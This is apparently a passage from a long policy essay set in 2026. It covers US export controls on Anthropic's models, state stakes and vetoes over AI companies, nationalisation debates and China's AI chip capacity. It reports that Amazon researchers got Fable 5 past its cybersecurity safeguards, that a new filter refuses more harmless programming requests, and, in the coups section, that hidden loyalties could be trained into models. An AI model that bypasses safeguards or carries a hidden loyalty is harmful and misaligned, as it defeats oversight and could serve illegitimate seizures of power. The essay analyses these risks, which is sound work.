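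Ordinary users send questions to Anthropic's computers and get answers back, but they never receive the models' parameters. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it a considerable stretch to call this a release of technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The bureau also treated remote use of cloud software as outside its controls in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which Mayer Brown found still posted on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote use under export control, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

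The department could argue that access amounts to a slow transfer, since foreign developers can train their own models on the models' answers. But the rules expressly exclude finished programs from deemed exports, even though engineers can, with great effort, reconstruct source code from them. Rozenshtein considers another theory, that an answer useful for a cyberattack might itself be controlled technology. That theory would cover some answers, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole.

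Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down, and the department lifted the controls a week later. Four members of Congress had already asked, in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), whether the department followed the statute's interagency and public-notice process for new controls on emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the bureau's head, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none for the kind of letter the department had used (S&P Global, 2026).

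### Security concern or political pressure

The order followed a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to do some cybersecurity work that its safeguards were supposed to block. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the method could make a cyber weapon usable. He also said the administration issued the order only after Anthropic refused its request to fix the weakness or withdraw the model.

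Anthropic called the weakness narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details of the concern, and argued that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by every frontier developer. The company later reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws Fable 5 had found for Amazon.

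Anthropic's evidence is the more specific, because the company names the models and others with the Amazon report could repeat the test, but Anthropic had a lot of money at stake. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that such evaluations happen at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's testing body. According to Anthropic, researchers from the centre later agreed that both the original and the improved safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If this is accurate, it counts against the government's case.

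Some observers thought the government was punishing Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave them some reason to think so when he called the order further proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Rozenshtein also cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable skills. But Anthropic had itself kept Mythos Preview from the public because of what the model could do. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Kahn (2026) quotes a cybersecurity researcher who thought a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

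The charge of a vendetta is weaker because, two weeks later, the administration restricted OpenAI's next model even though OpenAI had signed a deal with the Pentagon.

### Whether OpenAI had a choice

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities. OpenAI agreed and released the model to that group on 26 June. According to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026), the company would send the government names of customers and the government would respond.

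| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the restriction | Legally binding licence requirement | Request from White House offices |
| When it came | Three days after release | Before release |
| Who had access | Nobody at first, then about 100 US organisations (Mythos 5 only) | Customers the government had cleared |
| How long it lasted | 18 days | 13 days |

OpenAI presented the limit as voluntary, but in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* it objected to such a process becoming the long-term default. Accounts of a conversation between Lutnick and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, differ. In Axios's version, Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant agencies had tested and approved the model. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* relays a harsher version, in which Lutnick warned Altman not to release the model without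 approval.

Either way, OpenAI had just watched the department take a competitor's best models off the market in an afternoon. Kessler was open about the connection in July, when he told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models if they stayed outside the voluntary process. Formally, then, OpenAI complied with a request, but it had good reason to think that refusing would bring an order. GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July, after what OpenAI called a green light from the government. Altman said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them, according to Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*

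Anthropic's cooperation with the government did not protect it from the order either. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that the company had shown the government its model before release and worked with officials to reduce the risks, and questions how voluntary that review can be.

### The terms of the lifting, and later limits

Lutnick ended the licence requirement in return for three promises from Anthropic, according to a letter seen by Reuters (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic would look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises.

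Anthropic's own list of commitments goes further. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, officials get early access to the model and its safeguards, and company engineers work alongside government testers. The company will also set aside a significant amount of compute for government testing and research. It trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method in more than 99 percent of cases but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. The government therefore gave up a licence requirement of doubtful legality and gained a say in future models.

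The administration soon went beyond single cases. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials had begun to decide which companies could use the latest restricted models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the White House approves private companies' releases. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* says the programme is called Gold Eagle and that the White House describes participation as voluntary. In August, Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that the government would share its rules for vetting new models only with selected companies. Foreign governments therefore cannot look up the criteria to judge whether their hospitals will get the next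 model.

In November the bureau published a rule on remote access, but it concerns foreign customers' use of American chips in data centres and mainly targets China. Anthropic's newest restricted model, Mythos 5.2, is open only to vetted cyber defenders and life scientists, according to the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

The law behind the June order could also apply to models that a company never releases. A deemed export occurs when a foreign employee receives controlled technology, even if the technology is never released to the public. The June order applied to Anthropic's own staff for two weeks. Frontier laboratories employ many foreign researchers, so a similar letter could seriously disrupt work on an internal model. The voluntary review is built around a planned release, so it might not cover a model kept for internal use.

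### What the cutoff meant for other countries

Some members of the European Parliament and other European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and used it to argue that the EU needs its own AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) cites reports that the cutoff renewed efforts in several countries to rely less on American technology. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, points out that the same administration had been urging other countries to buy American AI. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients to find all software that might call either model and to identify which of their staff were foreign nationals.

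The order supports the view that America's allies depend on decisions in Washington. It applied to allies and adversaries alike. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, yet British users lost access to the model along with everyone else. American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, and on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to restore it to international partners. The US government and one American company settled the matter in talks between themselves.

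But Washington did not use this dependence in the way Hirschman described. It asked foreign governments for nothing, and the concessions came from Anthropic. The order was also poorly designed for pressing allies, because it took the models away from Americans too, which would make any threat to repeat it less believable. That limit may not last. If AI companies learn to sort users by nationality so that they can comply with future orders, the next cutoff could spare Americans and do Washington much less harm. Farrell and Newman had found that the US lacked a domestic means of cutting other states off from the internet. In June 2026 Washington improvised one for AI models, and it has been making the arrangement more permanent since.

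The reversal after 18 days suggests that the cutoff was costly. Rozenshtein predicted on 15 June that the government would want a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. The direct loss of sales was probably modest. Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year in May, or about $2.3 billion every 18 days, and it can have lost only part of that because its older models stayed available and Fable 5 had been out for just three days. Lost trust could cost more, but nobody has measured it.

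The short duration is weaker evidence about how long Washington would maintain a cutoff that hurt only foreigners. American customers had also lost the models, members of Congress were asking for explanations, and the government got something in return for backing down. Foreign companies would also find it much harder to lose a model they had built into their work over a year than one they had used for three days.

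How much a cutoff hurts depends on the user's alternatives. For ordinary office work, a foreign company could switch to an older Anthropic model, which Washington could also restrict, or run a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers, which Washington could not switch off. CEPA, a Washington think tank concerned with Europe, thinks Chinese competitors gained ground from the affair. Mythos 5 may be harder to replace in cyber defence. A power company needs to find its security flaws before an attacker does, and Anthropic describes the model as better than any other at finding and exploiting flaws. That advantage may be brief, since in early June Anthropic expected many other developers to have models of that class within six to twelve months. If some of those developers are Chinese and publish their models, an American order against a model like Mythos 5 would achieve much less, and Washington's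 leverage would depend on restricting a newer model that was still ahead.

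## How far the US government and AI companies are merging

The June 2026 order took two models off the market although the US government owned no part of the company that made them. A government can have a lot of power over an AI company without holding shares, and it can hold shares without having much power. Its possible roles run from buying a company's product to owning the company:

| Role of the government | What the role allows | American record up to December 2026 |
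|---|---|---|
| Customer | Set terms of purchase, or buy elsewhere | Pentagon contracts with several AI developers |
| Regulator | Make general rules for all companies | A voluntary review, an industry accord and pending bills |
| Holder of a veto | Stop a particular model | Anthropic's two models by order, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 by request |
| Shareholder without votes | Share in the profits | Intel, in practice |
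| Shareholder with votes | Help choose directors and block decisions | A Senate bill covering the largest AI developers |
| Owner | Run the company | No case, and President Trump has ruled it out |

A role further down the table doesn't always give the government more control. In June 2025 the government took a "golden share" in US Steel, a single share that lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters but carries almost no claim on profits. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalisation usually begins with stakes, procurement, export controls and vetoes rather than with a seizure, and by that definition the nationalisation of AI is already under way. The definition is probably too broad, because it would also cover most of the defence industry, which has depended on government orders for decades and is still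 privately owned.

### From unpaid grants to shares

In August 2025 the Trump administration took a 9.9 percent stake in Intel, the American chipmaker, using money that had largely been promised to the company already. Intel was due to receive subsidies under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law meant to bring chip factories back to the United States. The administration used $5.7 billion of unpaid grants, plus $3.2 billion from a programme for secure military chips, to buy 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each.

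The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so it is close to a non-voting shareholder. It also received warrants, which let it buy more shares later at a fixed price, but only if Intel gives up majority control of its factories. This makes selling the factories less attractive.

The investment has paid off so far. Intel's shares had risen nearly 400 percent by July 2026, during a broad rally in chip stocks, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*. The libertarian Cato Institute estimates that the administration holds stakes of some kind in about 20 private companies (cited in Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*).

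The government also takes a share of some chip sales to China. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold there in return for export licences, and in December Trump allowed Nvidia to sell a stronger chip, the H200, for a 25 percent share. Because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, the administration arranged to collect the 25 percent as an import tariff when the chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan. This gives the government income but no say in how Nvidia is run. It also creates a conflict of interest, because export controls are supposed to keep strong chips from a rival's military, but the government now earns money when it permits a sale.

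### Proposals for public stakes in AI developers

On 5 June 2026, a week before the order against Anthropic, Trump told reporters that the American public could become a partner of the AI companies. The idea came partly from Sam Altman of OpenAI, who first pitched it to Trump in early 2025, according to reporting cited by Ma (2026) in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. Companies would volunteer shares, and the returns might go to households as dividends.

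By July Altman was discussing a 5 percent government stake in OpenAI and hoped that other developers would offer the same. Axios noted that this would give the government a financial interest when it decides whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic called the offer a political move to win favour. A deal would be harder to arrange than Intel's, because the CHIPS Act doesn't cover AI developers and Congress would probably have to pass a new law.

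Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own a much larger share of AI companies. *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI* (Gioino, 2026) describes his bill as a one-time tax of 50 percent on the stock of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, paid in shares. A public fund would hold the shares and would have votes and as many board seats as the other owners, which the government could use to block decisions it thought harmful.

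Anthropic and the administration both denied having discussed a government stake in the company. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reports the same, citing a source who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic has supported another way to spread the gains from AI: investment accounts for everyone, with priority for people whose jobs are most exposed to it.

None of these plans had produced a public stake in an AI developer by October. Trump told TIME on 28 September that he would not nationalise the leading developers. When asked why the government didn't take shares in them as it had in Intel, he answered, "I might", according to *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) treats three bills as serious frontier AI legislation, and Sanders's bill is not one of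 them.

The proposals differ greatly in size. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading on 19 November, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). At that price, 5 percent of the company would be worth about $88 billion and half about $875 billion.

### The Pentagon as a customer

In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Even the full $200 million would be less than half a percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its May 2026 sales rate.

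In the dispute over terms of use, the Pentagon wanted Claude, Anthropic's family of models, for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The law on both uses is unsettled, and lawyers in the executive branch usually decide first what counts as lawful. Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even if those lawyers approved.

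Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February to give in. When it didn't, he announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). Hegseth's ban could have ruined Anthropic, because it would have applied to companies such as Amazon, which sells Anthropic compute and is also a Pentagon contractor.

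The formal measures that followed in March were narrower. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in two courts. After the courts issued conflicting early rulings, MeriTalk reported in April that Anthropic could not get defence contracts but could keep working with other agencies. Defence contractors could still use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

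In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and held that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she pointed out that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which made little sense if it feared sabotage.

A month later the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law defines supply-chain risk as the risk that somebody may sabotage a product, or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation, to deny or disrupt its use. The majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026) reasoned that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked, and that a recent dispute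 over a military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. It rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term and not because the company favours more regulation.

The judges therefore took different views of the government's motive. They also applied different laws, so both rulings could in principle survive. Anthropic's lawyer had argued that a customer who distrusts a product can simply stop buying it, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). This argument is good for the Pentagon's own purchases but weaker for Claude inside a contractor's software, where the Pentagon may not know that it is relying on the model.

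The appeals ruling could affect other AI developers, because all the leading ones train their models to refuse some requests. If refusals that developers openly build in count as manipulation, the Pentagon could threaten almost any of them with the same designation. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, calls the precedent troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

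The dispute suggests that buying from a company gives Washington fairly little control over it if the company has many other buyers. Anthropic lost its defence work but kept its two exceptions. The June export order, by contrast, led the company to make lasting promises within three weeks.

### From voluntary review to law

Trump had dinner with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, two days after the appeals ruling. On 29 September the White House published an executive order and an accord with the AI industry. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President JD Vance presented the accord as proof that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them. Leong (2026), in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*, describes the accord as a voluntary framework under which companies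 police themselves.

Within days Trump also created a "Super Intelligence Force". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). In early December the Force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. So the administration prefers voluntary arrangements but also sets deadlines, and companies remember what happened in June.

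Members of Congress want to put some of this into law. In November, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced a plan that became a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff has introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representative Lori Trahan has revised her earlier FRONTIER Act. None of these had become law by 4 December. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a confidential draft that Anthropic had also offered lawmakers.

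| Proposal | Who tests the models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block releases and limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Refuse the approval a model needs before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |
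| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, whom the developers may pay | Block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest towards merging state and company. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, which would close the gap in a review built around public releases. Officials could also require meaningful human oversight of development, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start, but the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once.

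A law could tie the state and the companies more closely together and still make the relationship less arbitrary. Hashim argues that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. But a statute would let any developer, not just a selected few, see the criteria and ask a court whether officials had followed them. Anthropic's draft has some of the same advantages, though a company that helps write the limits on a veto will naturally want them tight.

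### When companies have power over the state

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, argued in *The Technopolar Moment* (2021) that the largest technology companies had become powers in their own right. He wrote that they make the rules in digital spaces that governments don't fully control, and that they have their own foreign relations. After rioters attacked the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook and Twitter cut a sitting president off from his followers. In a 2025 sequel, *The Technopolar Paradox*, Bremmer gives the example of Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite network. Starlink kept Ukraine's army connected after the Russian invasion, but Musk declined to extend coverage for a Ukrainian attack near Crimea.

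AI companies influence Washington through lobbying, as Anthropic did with its draft bill, and through election spending. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. In early 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that takes the opposing side on regulation. The industry can achieve less as a whole because its members are partly spending against each other.

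People also move between the government and AI companies. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives, including senior figures from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI, as part-time lieutenant colonels to advise it on technology. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. David Sacks was a venture capitalist before he became Trump's AI adviser. These moves give officials expertise they badly need, but the people who write the rules may then know the companies' problems much better than other people's.

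The government's reliance on a few suppliers probably gives companies more power than any of this. On 27 February, Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but he gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. The war against Iran began the next day, while the Maven targeting system was still using Claude. Armed forces that have built a model into their routines can't replace it quickly, and until they do, its maker has some of the leverage that Hirschman saw in trade between unequal countries.

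Market values overstate this power. Anthropic's $1.75 trillion is an estimate of what its future profits are worth, not money it can spend. The US government spends about $7 trillion every year and can raise taxes, write laws and arrest people. The political scientist Stephen Walt made a similar point in a 2021 reply to Bremmer, arguing that technology companies have no armies and that their staff, buildings and cables are all on some state's territory. A government can still switch them off, as Anthropic's experience in June showed.

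Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon is the closest a company has come so far to successfully refusing its own government something the government badly wanted. Anthropic held out, but the Pentagon signed with OpenAI instead, so it lost a preferred supplier without losing the capability. The refusal would have worried the Pentagon much more if Anthropic had been the only developer with a good enough model, or if all the developers had refused together. Foreign governments are in a weaker position than Washington, because they can't compel an American company whose own government supports its refusal.

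### The case for and against nationalisation

The best-known forecast of a government takeover comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that the US would have some form of government project to build AGI by 2027 or 2028. He argued that a start-up could not protect AGI from Chinese spies, and that no government would let a start-up control superintelligence. He thought the companies might form a joint venture with the state, or work for it as aircraft makers work for the Pentagon, and did not expect the government to literally seize them.

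The dates he predicted have not passed yet, and events so far only partly match his forecast. The intelligence director now leads AI policy and officials have stopped releases, but the companies still own the models, employ the researchers and choose what to build. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, said in June that he had been warning other technology executives for six months that the state would nationalise their companies.

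In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders (not the senator) want public ownership for nearly the opposite reason. They doubt that AI is leading to superintelligence. In their view, the companies may never make a lasting profit, because the best models are nearly interchangeable, very expensive to train, lose their value within months and face free competitors that are only a little behind. If the companies fail, they want the government to take them over, move research to publicly run laboratories and operate the data centres like water or electricity utilities. They argue that this would also end the waste of several companies each training much the same model.

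Schneier and Sanders's plan for the government to take over AI companies would be cheap only if the companies failed first, because the US Constitution requires fair payment for property that the state takes. They published the plan in the summer, when technology shares were falling, but by November investors valued Anthropic at a quarter of what the federal government spends in a year. Running costs would also be a problem, since Schneier and Sanders put the federal research budget at $200 billion, less than Amazon alone plans to invest in 2026.

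Sacks makes the main argument against nationalisation. He warned in June that it would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already happening. A social network can only remove posts, but he fears that a government with its own AI could watch everyone, rewrite history and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. The United States would then have beaten China but ended up with a similar system of social control. The warning is serious, but it also applies to some of what the administration was already doing, and a week later Sacks defended the order against Anthropic.

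A smaller stake creates a conflict of interest rather than a danger of tyranny. Gioino reports the Cato Institute's objection that a referee who owns part of a team is no longer neutral. A government that owned 5 percent of OpenAI might hesitate to sue it or hold back a competitor's model. Kalash thinks strict separation could contain the problem. A separate public fund would hold the shares, with few or no voting rights, and the owner would get no special protection from competition or liability law. Neither the Intel stake nor the chip-revenue deal has that much separation, so it seems optimistic to expect it in the next deal.

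The United States nationalised its telephone and telegraph networks during the First World War, when President Woodrow Wilson put them under the Post Office. The government returned them after about a year, and the telephone business then became a regulated private monopoly until its break-up in 1984. Nationalised AI might be harder to return to private control, because a ruler could use it to weaken the institutions that would demand its return.

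### How a merger could remove checks on rulers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, explains how that could happen. Seizing or keeping power illegally has always required help from many people, including soldiers to follow orders and officials to process paperwork. Any of them may refuse or warn others. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, many of the soldiers he sent to parliament carried out their orders slowly and reluctantly. Lawmakers got inside and voted the decree down within hours.

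AI could make such people unnecessary. Suppose an illegal plan needs 2,000 people, and each has a 1 percent chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody does is

0.99²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000000002,

or about two in a billion. If software does most of the work and the plan needs only 20 people, the chance rises to 0.99²⁰, or 82 percent. People do not really decide independently, since fear can silence a whole unit at once, but a smaller staff clearly leaves fewer chances for somebody to object. The US Army's exercises with Maven cut a targeting staff by about the same proportion.

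Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three dangers. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI that is openly loyal to him alone. Someone could train a hidden loyalty into a model that the army or civil service later adopts. That loyalty might pass to later models, because AI increasingly helps to build them. Or a few people could keep the best system to themselves and use it for planning, hacking and propaganda while everyone else has much weaker AI.

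A close merger makes all three easier. If the president controls both the army and the only frontier developer, no independent company is left to refuse a request, and the courts and Congress may have no comparable AI to check what the executive is doing. To counter this concentration of control, Forethought proposes that developers train models to refuse to help with a coup, that outsiders search the models for hidden loyalties, that several institutions have access to the strongest systems, and that armed forces buy from more than one supplier.

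A model that refuses to help with a coup would need the same kind of built-in restrictions that the appeals court in the Pentagon dispute treated as a risk to national security. The Pentagon still has a fair complaint, because an elected government has a better claim than a private company to decide how a country defends itself. Congress could settle the matter by writing the limits into law, so that neither the company nor the president could change them alone.

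Keeping the companies private would not remove the danger either, because a chief executive could also plant a hidden loyalty in a model, perhaps more easily than a president, since fewer people would be watching. The argument also holds only if AI becomes far more dependable than the software that recommended a school in Minab as a target. Soldiers and officials are still indispensable, so there is time to decide who should inspect the models and whom the inspectors should answer to. Government evaluators inside a company might well find a loyalty that its staff had missed, but if they reported only to the president, nobody could count on them to reveal one that served the president.

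## China's state, its AI companies and its claim to be the second power

The Chinese Communist Party had ways of steering private companies long before Washington began taking shares in companies and vetoes over their decisions, and it now uses them on AI developers. The leading developers are not state firms. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) began as start-ups, and Alibaba and ByteDance are privately founded internet groups. The extent of the party's control over them matters for the claim that companies and states are merging, but whether China is a pole in AI depends more on their models and the chips they can get.

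### How the party steers private firms

The oldest channel is a party organisation inside the company, which the party's constitution requires wherever three or more members work. The Private Economy Promotion Law, in force since May 2025, gives these organisations a role in the "political guidance" of private firms. In a state company, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In a private company, it usually has no formal vote, so it probably helps the party mainly by giving it early notice of managers' plans.

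A small shareholding with special rights gives the state more influence. In the best-documented case, a firm partly owned by a fund of the internet regulator paid about $300,000 in 2021 for 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and named one of the subsidiary's three directors. The US government's golden share in US Steel works similarly, though the Chinese state's director sits on the subsidiary's board year-round.

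State funds also help AI companies grow. In January 2025 China set up a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion. Two months later Z.ai raised more than 1 billion yuan from funds backed by the city of Hangzhou, then 500 million from a state group in Zhuhai and 300 million from Chengdu.

Under the policy of military-civil fusion, China's armed forces draw on civilian technology and civilian firms compete for military work. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in September 2025 on 338 organisations that had each won at least two AI-related military contracts in 2023 and 2024. Nearly three-quarters reported no state ownership. The military also obtains technology without contracts. *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents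 in which military-linked researchers trained small models on the outputs of American ones. The Pentagon also buys from private developers, but no Chinese developer is known to have publicly refused its country's armed forces in the way Anthropic refused the Pentagon.

The Chinese government put more pressure on companies to buy Chinese chips during 2025. In September, the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering a chip that Nvidia had designed for China. In November, Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding could use only Chinese chips, and that those less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign ones.

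Beijing also limits how freely AI staff and companies can leave China. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had advised AI executives not to travel to the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek staff had handed in their passports. Manus, a maker of AI agents, had moved from China to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025 for more than $2 billion. China's commerce ministry opened a review in January 2026, and in April the country's planning agency ordered the parties to undo the deal, even though neither company was formally Chinese.

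### Companies and cities that go their own way

Companies still evade or ignore some of this. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, reportedly with official encouragement. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, found that the chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model and that the company still produced most of its output on Western hardware. Other companies rent Nvidia chips abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

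Local governments also have competing aims. Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu all bought stakes in the same Beijing AI developer, largely because each wanted some of its business. Many cities built data centres that then stood partly idle, and in July 2025 Xi Jinping asked officials whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. Some poorer provinces nevertheless later cut electricity prices by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips.

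The party can therefore block a sale or keep an engineer in the country far more easily than it can get a good model trained on inferior chips. Its vetoes look increasingly like those Washington used in June 2026. The clearest remaining difference is that a Chinese company has little prospect of beating the security authorities in court.

### Horinger and Huawei

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI sites in China. Cottier and Bye estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (2026) that the site has about 7 percent of the compute of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

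Cottier and Bye worked from satellite images of the Horinger campus. AI chips give off a lot of heat, so the number and size of the cooling units on a roof show roughly how much power the computers beneath can use. One zone had so few cooling towers that they left it out. In the other two they found four finished buildings, and moving fans, parked cars and water vapour suggested that three were running. They assumed those three were filled with the chips Huawei was selling at the time, about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C and 8,000 of an older type. One 910C equals about 0.76 of an H100, so the total is roughly 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Even at the top of that range, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's compute.

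Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Horinger site will hold 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. Epoch searched China's main data-centre regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. A report relayed by James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, seems to contradict that, because the Z.ai site would hold about 476,000 H100-equivalents if it used its full gigawatt and had the same computing capacity per watt as Horinger. But Z.ai has switched on only part of the site, and the same report credits the company with several clusters of 10,000 chips, a much smaller total.

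The site is small because Huawei makes few chips and each is weak. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, compare the two companies' output for 2026:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei's compute output is under 4 percent of Nvidia's, or at most 6 percent according to Epoch AI's longer report. Some of that output depends on foreign components that China can no longer buy freely. Huawei's leading chip last year contained processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile in 2026. High-bandwidth memory limits production the most. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

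Huawei's lack of spare chips matters just as much for a two-power order. In September 2026 it shelved plans to sell AI chips abroad because demand in China exceeded supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). For now, a country that loses access to American chips can't get replacements from China in any significant number.

### What the chip counts leave out

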